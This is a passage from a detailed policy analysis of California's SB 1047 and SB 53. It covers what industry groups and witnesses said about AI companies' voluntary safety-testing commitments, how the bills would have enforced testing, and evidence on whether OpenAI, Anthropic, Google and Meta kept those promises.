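The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, is separate from CalChamber. Its executive vice president Tom Quaadman wrote to Newsom on 22 August that the bill's requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024)). He did not say which efforts he meant, or what would have to happen before the requirements were no longer premature. Congresswoman Lofgren had made a full argument that safety tests were immature in her letter of 7 August, but Quaadman cited the letter only to share her concern about the bill's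 scope.

Quaadman's two complaints, that the bill duplicated federal efforts and that it came too early, are in some tension. If the federal government already required the same things, it could hardly be too early to require them. The complaints are compatible if by "federal efforts" he meant research and guidance still under way, but then the bill would not have duplicated them, since neither obliges a company to test. He wrote nothing about tests that companies ran themselves.

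CCIA came closest to endorsing a voluntary system. In a statement on 29 August, the day of the Senate's final vote, CCIA (2024) said that it supported "voluntary measures proposed by the White House" and NIST. In the next sentence, it said that it opposed SB 1047 because the bill held developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology instead of focusing on the people who misused it. This objection was about liability. CCIA did not say that voluntary measures were enough, though a reader could infer that from the two sentences.

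### What witnesses told the committees

Daylami and a senior counsel from Chamber of Progress were the two main witnesses against the bill at the hearing on 2 April, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). TechNet and CCIA sent people to register their opposition. Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, said he had received only two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls", though he did not say who had called.

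Daylami told the senators that the requirements were vague and perhaps technically infeasible. The witness from Chamber of Progress added that even a model's developers do not fully understand how it reaches its decisions. She said this made it "nearly impossible" to ensure that a model stayed below the bill's threshold for hazardous capabilities. Her objection went further than the complaint Meta's Rob Sherman made in June about missing benchmarks, because she described a problem with the technology itself that a few more years might not solve.

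At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, Daylami testified again, this time alongside a speaker from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. The speaker conceded that the bill would not cover the company's current model, but worried that it would hold back the larger models that small firms build on. TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and several other groups then registered their opposition, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

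Nobody at either hearing spoke in the name of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. That fits the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of registered positions for the June hearing. The companies could still have testified elsewhere, because the bill also went through the Senate's Governmental Organization and Appropriations committees and the Assembly's Judiciary and Appropriations committees. They could also have lobbied legislators privately.

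The opponents who testified at these two hearings did not say that companies already tested their models, but the bill's supporters said so repeatedly in June. Wiener said that safety evaluation was something "the large labs all say that they are doing or intend to do", and he mocked people who called it impossible while signing agreements in Seoul to do it. Bauer-Kahan said that many of CalChamber's members already carried out risk assessments.

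Ari Kagan, who spoke for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, used the Seoul promises to argue that a law was necessary. He said Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised measures similar to those the bill required, but that relying on promises alone would punish responsible companies, because they would fall behind less careful ones. His argument holds even if no company breaks its promise, since a company that fully intends to test still has some reason to want its competitors bound to do the same.

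The most concrete information came from Chris Painter, a witness who took no position on the bill. He was policy director of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety testing. When a legislator asked how long tests for catastrophic risks took, Painter estimated that they took weeks, but fewer than ten, and cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. For a model that cost $100 million to train, he said, this would be a single-digit percentage of that cost.

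His figures support the feasibility argument, with two qualifications. First, they describe what it took to find early evidence that the models of the time lacked a dangerous capability, and a model closer to having one might need much more testing. Second, he said that people were still developing many different ways to run the tests, which is part of what the bill's critics meant when they called the science immature.

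Opponents had a good reason to leave existing testing out of their testimony, although none of them stated it. They were telling legislators that the bill's requirements were unworkable or impossible, and adding that their largest members already tested for the same dangers would have helped Wiener. They could have replied that testing a model is easier than certifying it to a state. That would have been a strong reply in April, when the bill still required a determination before training. By June, Bauer-Kahan's committee was removing the limited duty exemption that had replaced the determination, and the difference between testing and certifying was smaller.

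Daylami argued in June that the federal government was acting even if Congress was not. Bauer-Kahan asked her what federal measure was enforceable. Daylami answered that her coalition wanted to see the results of the federal work before deciding whether California needed to build on it. Wiener added that nothing enforceable was coming out of the federal government. Daylami and Wiener both overlooked the binding reporting duty in Biden's executive order, which Daylami had cited in March. It would have been her best answer, though only a partial one, because it required companies to report their tests but did not require them to run any.

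### Whose views were these?

Wiener told the Senate committee in April that Chamber of Progress's members included Google and Meta, and the association's witness did not dispute this when speaking again later in the hearing. Because Wiener was the association's opponent, his remark is weaker evidence than a 2024 membership list would be, and he did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. The remark is also about an association that did not sign Daylami's letters of March, May or September and did not mention voluntary commitments in its own.

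Those letters name the associations in the coalition but not their member companies. If CalChamber was right that many members had signed the White House commitments, those members probably included some of the four companies, since they were four of the fifteen signatories. This inference depends on the vague word "many", and it doesn't establish which company belonged to which association.

Even a complete membership list would show only that a company helped support an organization that opposed the bill, not that it read a particular letter, agreed with every argument in it, or was one of the members the association had in mind. When Bauer-Kahan pressed Daylami on federal enforcement, Daylami was careful not to speak for her members, saying it was "too early for me to say anything, certainly on behalf of my members".

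Chamber of Progress took a position that differed sharply from the research of its member Google. In a March 2024 letter, O'Boyle dismissed fears of machines running amok as fiction. That same month, Google DeepMind published its tests of whether Gemini could spread copies of itself. Its researchers evidently thought the possibility real enough to measure, so the letter did not reflect Google's research.

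The press reports about Meta and Google support a somewhat stronger inference about their views than association membership alone. Korte and Gardiner wrote that the two companies had mostly let associations speak for them until June. If a company stays silent while its association campaigns against a bill, it is fair to assume that the company accepts the campaign's main aim. But this is not enough to attribute any of the associations' statements about voluntary commitments to either company.

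The companies' own statements are a better guide to their views than their trade association memberships. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), Sherman told lawmakers that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger open-source models, "rely on standards that do not exist, and introduce regulatory fragmentation". Daylami had made versions of all four complaints in the spring. Newsday also reported that Meta and Google, like other opponents, wanted rules aimed at people who exploit AI systems for harm instead of at developers. At least in Meta's case, these statements show the company's position on these points directly.

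The press did not report Meta or Google using the White House commitments against the bill. OpenAI did cite them in its letter of 21 August. Much like CalChamber, it used them as part of a case for leaving regulation to the federal government. Anthropic cannot have shared the coalition's position, whatever associations it belonged to. Its chief executive was telling Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs while Daylami was telling legislators that no amendment could fix SB 1047.

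## If the companies already tested, what would a legal duty have added?

SB 1047 would have added little to the testing done by a company that kept its promises. It would have let outsiders find out whether the company had run the tests, and let a court order it to run them. The bill's supporters argued that a duty to test would be easy to meet because the companies had already promised to test, and they were right about that. But the bill also provided for audits, liability and penalties, which the companies had not promised to accept.

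### The supporters' challenge

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June 2024 that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures "these developers already claim to implement". By writing "claim", the staff challenged the companies, since the assessments would add little burden for a company that already followed those procedures, and any company facing a large burden was probably doing less than it claimed.

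The committee's staff drew only the first conclusion, that the bill was not onerous. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employees, drew something like the second in August. But the staff had evidently thought about the companies' motives. They opened their analysis with a passage from an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that their industry had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

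The staff also called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight". That can be consistent with the claim that the bill demanded little, because a legal duty can add little work for a company that already does what it requires but a lot for one that only says it does.

Other supporters used the comparison to reassure people who worried that the bill would harm innovation. According to TIME, experts including Yoshua Bengio wrote in a letter that large developers had already committed to many of the bill's safety measures. A Change.org petition, *Governor Newsom*, described the bill as requiring "basic safety testing" and reasonable precautions, and called these expectations "strikingly similar to voluntary commitments". That describes the testing duties fairly but omits the audits and enforcement by the Attorney General.

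On 9 September, with the bill on Governor Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google, Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The San Francisco Standard, as cited by Tech.co, counted 37 signatories who still worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

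The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harms, and to adopt reasonable safeguards.

The employees' statement is useful evidence against anyone who called such testing impossible, because some of the signatories had worked on AI safety inside these companies. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the bill, because the sentences Axios quoted did not mention audits or fines, or claim that the companies' existing tests were good enough. The 37 people do not represent the views of three companies that employ many thousands, but they show that opposition to the bill was not unanimous inside the companies that opposed it.

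### The promises and the bill, duty by duty

The table compares the White House and Seoul commitments with the bill's final text.

| Question | Voluntary commitments | Final SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the duties bind? | Companies that chose to sign: fifteen at the White House by September 2023, sixteen at first in Seoul | Every developer of a covered model |
| Which harms must they test for? | White House: weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. Seoul: severe risks, with thresholds that each company sets | Critical harms only |
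| Who chooses the tests? | The company | The developer, but a court can decide whether it took reasonable care |
| Who sees the results? | The public sees what the company reports; governments and other companies receive information about dangerous capabilities | The auditor sees unredacted material; the Attorney General receives the outcome; the public sees redacted versions of the SSP and the audit report |
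| Can anyone stop a release? | Only the company, which promised in Seoul to hold back a model above its own threshold | The law forbids release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, and a court can enforce this |
| Who audits? | Nobody has to, although outside experts take part in red-teaming | An independent auditor, every year from 2026 |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism, but no penalty under the commitments themselves | An injunction, damages, and fines if there is harm or an imminent threat |

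The promises and the bill are most similar in what a company must test for and who picks the tests. A company that tested for everything it had promised the White House would have tested for most of the bill's critical harms.

The bill would have changed more for companies that had never signed the voluntary commitments. A new developer could train a covered model without promising to test it, and because the commitments were voluntary, nobody could use them to make it sign. Companies that had signed stood to gain something from a law that also covered such a competitor, as Ari Kagan argued to the Assembly committee in June.

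For companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, SB 1047 would mainly have changed who could check their decisions. Under the commitments, a company decided what to report about its tests, whether a model had crossed a threshold, and what to do if it had. The bill would still have let the company make these decisions first, but an auditor, the Attorney General and finally a judge could then have questioned them.

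### What happens if a developer skips a test?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using computing power that costs $120 million at average cloud prices. In its published safety plan, the developer promised that specialists would test before release whether the model can break into a replica of a water utility's control system. The test would take six weeks and a competitor is about to launch, so the developer skips the test and releases its model in March 2026.

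Under the voluntary commitments, a developer that skips a promised test has broken its word but may face no further consequences. Nobody outside the company has a right to know that the test did not happen, though a careful reader might notice that the published report on the model does not mention it. The company could then say that its plans had changed, and rewrite the plan. Its Seoul promise to hold back a model above its risk threshold does not help much either, because without the test the company may not know whether the model exceeds that threshold.

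With or without SB 1047, if the developer told the public that it had run the test, a regulator could try to treat the claim as a deceptive business practice. If somebody later used the model to attack a utility, the victims could also sue for negligence under ordinary law.

Under the final bill, the same decision would have had more consequences:

1. By releasing the model, the developer breaks its duty to carry out its SSP as written. If it has no other evidence about cyberattacks, it has arguably also failed to assess the model before release.
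2. Within 30 days, the chief technology officer or someone more senior has to sign a statement of compliance that describes the testing. The officer must either reveal the gap or conceal it in a document filed with the state.
3. At the annual audit, an independent auditor compares the SSP with the test records and finds nothing for the water utility. The auditor reports the violation, and the developer has to publish the report with any permitted redactions.
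4. At any time, an employee who knows about the skipped test can tell the Attorney General, and the law forbids the developer to retaliate.
5. The Attorney General can ask a court to order the developer to run the test, and perhaps to suspend access to the model until it has.

None of these steps would have led to a fine for skipping the test. The bill would have allowed the 10 percent penalty only for a violation on or after 1 January 2026 that either caused harm or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A missing test result alone would probably not have met the second condition, but it might have if the state could show that the model could carry out such attacks and that somebody was preparing to use it for one.

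Now suppose that in August an attacker uses the model to damage a pumping station, and a worker is injured. A fine would no longer depend on an imminent threat. Any bodily harm, property damage or theft would be enough, even if it was not a critical harm, but the violation would have to have caused it. The developer could argue that the test would have missed the weakness even if the developer had run it, and the state would have to persuade a court otherwise.

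If it succeeded, the fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of $120 million, or $12 million. For a later violation that also met the conditions, the maximum would be 30 percent, or $36 million. A court could impose less. It is also unclear how a court would have counted violations, because a developer that skips a test may break several duties at once, and the bill did not specify whether breaking the second duty would count as a "subsequent violation".

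The figures are also correct only if all $120 million counts. The bill based the fine on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training, so wages would not count, and abandoned experiments probably would not either. If $10 million of the total had been spent on a failed training run, the maximum fines would fall to $11 million and $33 million. If roughly $20 million or more did not count, the model would not be a covered model, and the developer would have owed the state none of these duties.

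A fine of this size would have been a modest deterrent on its own. Suppose the skipped test would have cost $2 million, within the range Chris Painter of METR had given the Assembly committee. A developer that cared only about the fine would expect to save money by skipping the test unless it thought the chance of paying the full $12 million was higher than one in six. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which could be far larger than the fine after a serious attack.

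Oddly, the harm condition also meant that the state could have fined this developer for punishing an employee who reported the skipped test, but not for skipping it, unless harm had occurred or the threat was imminent. Without showing any harm, the state could also have fined a cloud provider that failed to check a large customer, or an auditor who recklessly broke the audit rules. So before harm occurred, the bill relied on exposure and court orders to make developers test.

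### Can a company support testing and oppose the bill?

The opponents' best answer to the committee's challenge is that a company can intend to run every test it has promised and still object to other parts of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) took roughly this position when it asked Newsom for a veto. It agreed that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical", but objected to liability, "unrealistic guarantees" and the duty to be able to shut a model down. This answer is stronger for some objections than for others.

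The bill would have added legal exposure that the voluntary commitments lacked. It voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation to someone else, so a developer could not have protected itself by making customers accept the risk. It also required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability. The Chamber's complaint of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" misdescribes the final bill, which let the state penalize a developer only for breaking a duty, and the central duties were to take reasonable care.

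The objection that the bill's standards were vague is stronger. Its four considerations for judging reasonable care were only "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have written a good plan, followed it exactly and still lost in court. A company following its own policy knows when it has done enough because it sets the standard. Supporters would reply that this is the problem with relying on company policies, but wanting a clearer rule doesn't show that a company isn't testing.

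The final text let developers choose and revise their tests, so a complaint about fixed methods is weak against it. The closest it came to fixing a method was requiring developers to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. That could cause problems for tests that depend on a few experts or on sensitive information about weapons, but the bill required the record only "as and when reasonably possible".

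A company could also accept a legal duty but want a different government to enforce it. OpenAI took this view, which is consistent with running tests.

One common objection to the bill is hard to reconcile with the companies' promises. In August 2024 NetChoice (2024), a trade association, published a joint letter in which opponents told Newsom that no amendment had fixed the bill's fundamental problem, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories could hold this view without contradiction, but that would be harder for a company that had promised the White House to red-team its models and had promised in Seoul to stop developing any it could not make safe enough. Those promises concern development, and the companies made them because they accepted that some misuse is easier to prevent before release.

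The supporters' challenge therefore works against some of the companies' arguments but not others. A company that had signed the commitments could not credibly say that testing for catastrophic risks was impossible or too expensive. After Seoul, it could not object in principle to publishing a safety plan or holding back a dangerous model. But it could reasonably oppose the audits, the liability rules and the open-ended legal standard. Lobbying against the bill is also poor evidence that a company had overstated its testing, since a company with good reasons to dislike those provisions would have opposed the bill whether or not it ran its tests.

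### What SB 53 kept

Newsom still wanted the state to act when he vetoed SB 1047. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) quoted him as saying that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He convened a group of experts, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a successor bill based on their recommendations. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented it as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments.

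In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The Legislature treated existing practice as the starting point for a law, while someone making the substitution argument would have treated it as a reason not to pass one.

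SB 53 kept the written plan, now called a frontier AI framework, and the developer's freedom to choose its own tests. The developer must publish its framework and comply with it. In a coalition letter published by Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored both bills, supporters described this as a duty to "write, follow, and publish" plans for testing. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. This is more public disclosure than SB 1047 required. Under that bill, developers had to keep their test results and report the outcome to the Attorney General, but did not have to publish the results.

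Legislators changed which developers the law binds and which harms it covers. The threshold is still 10^26 operations, now without the $100 million cost condition, but most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, whereas SB 1047 also covered attacks in which a model gave a human attacker precise instructions.

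SB 53 dropped SB 1047's annual audit, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its duty to take reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that an earlier version would have required audits from 2030. Developers now have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to commission an audit. A company that has promised in its framework to hold back dangerous models must keep that promise, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

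Penalties changed the most. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, from a large developer that breaks its own framework, without having to show harm. The earlier maximum was $10 million, according to the September analysis.

The developer that skipped its water-utility test would therefore be easier to fine under SB 53, if its revenue is high enough. The state could act as soon as it learned of the broken promise, without waiting for an attack. But the fine would be at most a twelfth of what SB 1047 allowed after harm. A developer that thought only about the fine would skip a $2 million test even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state could prove several violations.

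SB 53 could also encourage companies to promise less. If the developer had never promised the water-utility test, skipping it would not have violated its framework. Under SB 1047, the state could still have argued that reasonable care required the test. The state cannot argue that under SB 53, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to describe its tests in general terms. The duty to publish partly offsets this incentive, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks.

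"Codifying voluntary commitments" describes SB 53 much better than it described SB 1047. SB 53's enforcement resembles the pre-catastrophe part of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, since the state can punish a company for ignoring or misrepresenting its plan but not for having a poor one. SB 53 lacks the proposal's other part, liability after a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

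The law also contains a limited version of OpenAI's August 2025 proposal that California accept agreements made elsewhere as compliance. The state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet a federal standard instead of the state's, but only for reporting serious incidents, and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, even if the standard comes from an otherwise voluntary guidance document.

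SB 53 is a partial test of the opponents' best answer, because it left out several of the things they had said they objected to. Anthropic supported it, according to the September analysis. The Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. These associations apparently objected to more than liability and audits, although the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

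## Did the companies keep their voluntary testing promises?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta tested their models, as they had promised. They were less dependable about allowing enough time for the tests, publishing the results promptly and following their own rules on when to hold a model back. The 2024 argument that voluntary testing made a law unnecessary depended on the companies doing all of these things.

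In most of the lapses, either the promise was too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept it, or the company later rewrote it. Only a few were plainly broken promises. Openly rewriting a promise is more honest than breaking it, but it is little better for a legislator who decided against a law because of the original promise.

### What was public while the bill was being debated

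The most detailed complaint that summer was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post cited three anonymous sources in reporting that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

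OpenAI partly agreed. A member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the company was rethinking how it did them. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyze them. But the team had rehearsed the tests and agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier version, which it had already tested, if the results were alarming. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had done extensive internal and external testing to comply with the White House commitments.

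OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) supports Held on the amount of testing. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries tested successive versions of the model, starting in early March. But they continued until late June, more than a month after the launch. Held said that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features for more safety work, which may partly explain the delay. The system card covers the whole testing period, so OpenAI must have published it more than a month after the launch.

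None of this clearly broke a promise. OpenAI had told the White House that it would red-team its models and publish reports on them, but it had not promised to test for a minimum time or to publish by launch day. The case still weakens the argument that voluntary testing could substitute for regulation, because it suggests that OpenAI let a launch date determine how long the tests could last. Outsiders learned that the tests had been compressed into a week only because employees talked to a newspaper.

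Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two former OpenAI employees who wrote to Governor Newsom in August, had described a more serious lapse to the New York Times. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. Roose (2024) reported in June that Kokotajlo had been told Microsoft skipped this review in 2022, when it tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained an early GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

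Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's copy of the article includes only that denial. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run a small trial using an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. OpenAI's spokesperson told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record, but the article includes no specific answer from OpenAI about India.

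Microsoft had therefore broken a rule that it and OpenAI had set for themselves, but not the White House commitments, which the companies made the year after the trial. The former employees' letter to Newsom blamed OpenAI for the deployment, but in Roose's account Microsoft ran it. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance.

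The India case also shows how little the public can learn from a company's description of its own safety process. In 2023, Microsoft described the joint board as a "comprehensive pre-release review process" that the companies had set up well ahead of any regulation, and named GPT-4 as one of the models reviewed. This was accurate for GPT-4's official release, but a reader would not have guessed that Microsoft had already given users an early version without the review.

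Legislators also had some reason to doubt that companies were giving governments the access they had promised. After the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government told Parliament it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Politico then reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release.

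Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* (May 2024) quoted the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as saying that the reported lack of access would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission. In its press release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access and to publish their reasons. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether, before deployment, it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, but received no answer.

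The institute gave a more favorable account that month. In *Our fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024, before its 2025 name change), the institute's chair wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". He described the Bletchley deal as an agreement by companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to "collaborate on safety evaluations". A company that let the institute test its models only after release could have kept that promise but broken the one the government described to Parliament. Neither the committee nor the institute named a company that had refused, so their statements do not show that any of the four broke its promise.

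The institute's access had grown by October 2025, when a British minister said it evaluated models before and after deployment and had tested more than 30 since November 2023. He was answering a question about making such tests compulsory, and he described the testing as voluntary collaboration (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### How well did they keep the White House commitments?

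In July 2024, while the bill was still before the Assembly, MIT Technology Review marked the first anniversary of the White House commitments by asking the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. All but Inflection replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) later reported that the magazine had found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, public reporting, or letting outsiders report problems. A legislator could therefore have cited independent reporting that the companies were testing, though the evidence came mostly from the companies' own short answers.

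Wang and colleagues checked much more thoroughly. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and scored all sixteen companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company received a point for a question only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole group discussed the cases where they disagreed.

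The average score was 53 percent, and the four companies in the SB 1047 debate all did better than that.

| Company | Score | Questions satisfied, out of 30 | Red-teaming covered every listed risk | Shared non-public information with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | 23 | No | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 | No | No |

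The last two columns are more relevant to SB 1047 than the totals, which also include points for watermarking, privacy and education. Of the sixteen companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered every risk area named in the commitments. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned through their agreements with US AISI. US AISI announced those agreements eight days after OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener, so neither company could have earned the point that way at the time of the letter.

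A missing point does not prove that a company broke a promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to publish evidence for most of their other commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have acted on a commitment without disclosing it. Google and Meta, for example, may have tested for all the listed risks and left some of the results out of their reports.

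But a high score does not show that a company's testing was dependable. The questions were mostly about whether a company had done something at all, and the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where the company had also done things that worked against the commitment. OpenAI lost no points for rushing its tests of GPT-4o. It would also have kept its points for red-teaming if it had found a serious problem and released the model anyway, because the commitments did not forbid that.

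The study came out in August 2025, but it is mostly evidence about 2024 because the researchers used information published up to the end of 2024. It supports both the companies' claim that they tested their models and Dario Amodei's complaint to Newsom that outsiders had no way to verify what a company did. Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments should be specific and publicly verifiable, which would mean asking more of companies than the White House had.

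### Did they publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul?

In the month Newsom vetoed the bill, only four companies had published a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Another thirteen had promised to publish one by February 2025, and many of them broke that promise by publishing late or never publishing one. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had by then signed the pledge still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

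Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the policies published under the Seoul commitments. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack, unless it could reduce the risk enough. Seven months earlier, Meta's Rob Sherman had told California's lawmakers that no benchmarks existed for the tests in SB 1047. By publishing these thresholds, Meta showed that it could commit to acting on test results without a shared benchmark.

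Whether Meta fully kept its Seoul promise is disputed. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories a few days after the Paris summit and concluded that most of them, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise. The group campaigns for stricter AI safety, and the Seoul commitments left it plenty of room for judgment. Companies agreed to define intolerable risks, for example, but the commitments did not specify how precise the definitions had to be. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework is open to interpretation. If a rival's model could already help somebody carry out the same attack, Meta might conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

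Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar problems throughout the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent, and Anthropic's framework scored highest. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another.

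These scores measure what the companies promised in their documents, and a company could do more or less than it promised. The researchers also chose the standard, which they took from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote this assessment. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to match the nuclear industry, so a low score is not a breach of them.

The wording of the frameworks matters most for the substitution argument. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Some measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them gradually lower their standards together. The researchers concluded that the wording made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. Companies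 may make such promises sincerely and have good technical reasons for leaving them flexible, but outsiders cannot rely on them.

Most of this was unavailable in 2024, when only a few frameworks existed. California's legislators could see that several companies, including Meta, had promised frameworks but not yet published them, and that the legislature would have to vote before the deadline for publishing them.

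### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing, then published a first model card (a short document describing a model and its tests) in April. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its promises. In a letter released by the activist group PauseAI UK, they wrote that the delay "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

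Google DeepMind at first did not answer journalists who asked whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with governments. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute, but TIME confirmed that the institute did not have access before the release.

Both of the lawmakers' complaints are less simple than the headline suggests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it assessed risks, but neither promise set a deadline. Its first card came sooner after release than OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o had. Still, people were using the model before anyone outside the company could read its safety test results, which defeats much of the purpose of such a report.

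Whether Google broke a promise on access for the institute depends on what it agreed to at Bletchley. It did if it agreed to testing before deployment, as the British government had told Parliament, but not if it agreed only to collaborate. The Seoul commitments do not settle the question, because they required companies only to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing their models. A duty with a specific deadline would have left much less room for dispute about whether Google complied.

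This happened after the veto, so it can't show what Google was doing in the summer of 2024. But the 2023 and 2024 promises didn't rule it out, and anyone reading them at the time could have seen that they set no deadline for reporting test results.

### Promises that the companies changed

Most frameworks are built from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has reached a given level of danger. The promise is worth less if the company can change what it has to do once a model reaches that level.

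Anthropic made the best-known change. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a system of Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports instead.

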